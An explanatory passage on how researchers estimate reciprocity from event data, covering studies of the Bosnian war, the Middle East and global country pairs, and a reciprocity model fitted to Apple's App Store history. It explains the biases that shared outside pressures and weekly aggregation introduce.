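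Statistical studies use longer records. Researchers collect news reports of what each government or army did to the other, score each event from very hostile to very cooperative, and add up the scores for each week. If x is one side's score and y is the other's, a simple version of the method estimates

y(t+1) = a + s·y(t) + r·x(t) + error.

Here, s measures how far y's behaviour persists, and r is the estimated slope of y's response to x. A second equation estimates how x responds to y. Researchers often include several past weeks and more than two parties.

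In *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997) applied this approach to weekly data on the war in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995. A positive slope indicates reciprocity. They call a negative slope bullying, where one side becomes more hostile after receiving cooperation and backs down after meeting hostility. They found reciprocity between some of the parties, and that Serb forces behaved more cooperatively towards the Bosnian government after hostile action by NATO. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) extended this work on three-sided responses to the Middle East.

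*The dynamics of mass killings* (Schneider, Bussmann and Ruhe, 2012) used a different measure of the Bosnian war, the number of Bosniac and Serb civilians killed or harmed each week, and found a more one-sided pattern. Bosniac violence against civilians rose when Serb atrocities increased, but Serb violence was not a response to Bosniac violence. Serb violence fell after Serb forces had conquered territory. Violence can't build up through mutual retaliation if one side doesn't respond, however strongly the other side does.

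Schneider and colleagues also found that Bosniac violence rose when fighting was particularly intense. Such conditions can affect both sides at once and make them appear to respond to each other. Suppose neither side responds to the other, and each side's weekly score is the sum of a shared outside pressure and its own random variation. The pressure and the two random parts have equal variance. The random parts are drawn anew each week, while the pressure has a correlation of 0.8 from one week to the next.

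A regression of one side's score on the other's previous score then gives a slope of 0.40, although the true slope is zero. Including the side's own previous score lowers the estimate to 0.27. The bias remains because both sides are still under the same pressure as last week, so either side's behaviour last week helps to predict the other's this week. More years of data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

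Fast replies are also hard to trace in weekly data. If one side retaliates on Tuesday for an attack on Monday, both events fall in the same weekly total, and the correlation within that week doesn't show who responded to whom. *The Dynamics of Reciprocity, Accountability, and Credibility* deals with this by fitting four models to data on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, each with different assumptions about which party's actions, or which public's opinions, affect the others within the same period.

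*Detecting reciprocity at a global scale*, a newer study, looks beyond individual wars. For pairs of countries, it checks whether one country's record contains enough information to reconstruct the other's, as it should if the other has influenced it. It found reciprocity in many pairs, and those pairs tended to maintain more cooperation. News coverage could create some of this pattern if reporters look for retaliation after an attack and ignore similar events at other times, so the researchers tested how various amounts of biased news would affect their results. Strong shared pressures can still make two records resemble each other, and countries that cooperate more may respond more closely to each other because they already have more dealings.

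Stronger evidence would come from something that changes one side's behaviour without directly affecting the other. For example, if a new government made concessions for purely domestic reasons, a later change by its rival would be more likely to be a response. A government following Osgood's plan could also choose the dates of its concessions by lot, so that outside pressures did not determine the schedule. Researchers could then compare the rival's behaviour after those dates with its behaviour at other times.

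### A model fitted to Apple's App Store

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, model reciprocity between firms that both cooperate and compete. In one of their examples, a platform owner changes the software its developers rely on. Developers invest more in their apps if the owner provides good documentation and plenty of notice, but delay updates or look for another platform if it gives them little help. The owner adjusts its policy in response.

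In the model, each firm compares its partner's average behaviour over several recent periods with a baseline. Its response is tanh(κx), where x is the difference from the baseline and κ controls how sharply the firm reacts, scaled by trust and dependence on the partner. With κ = 1, a difference of 0.5 gives a value of 0.46, while a difference of 2 gives 0.96. Small differences therefore produce nearly proportional responses, but the response never exceeds a fixed limit, so a spiral can start without growing for ever.

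Pant and Yu ran the model with 15,625 combinations of settings, and it usually produced cooperation, punishment and forgiveness as intended. This shows that the model works over a wide range of settings, but Pant and Yu had built reciprocity into it. They also fitted it to the history of Apple's App Store from 2008 to 2024, which they divide into five phases, from early symbiosis through crisis to adjustment. The model scored 43 out of 51 points on their validation scale.

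That score shows that reciprocity can describe the history, but not that reciprocity caused it. As more people bought iPhones, Apple and its developers both had reason to invest more, whatever the other did. Lawsuits and new regulation could also have changed both sides' behaviour in later years. With only one platform, there is no comparable history without reciprocity.

A more demanding test would set each side's response to the other to zero and make both sides' behavior depend on iPhone sales and legal pressure instead. If that version fit about as well, the original model's fit would not be evidence of reciprocity. Pant and Yu's model would gain much more support if it fit better than that alternative and then, with its settings unchanged, predicted how developers responded to policy changes on Google's app store.
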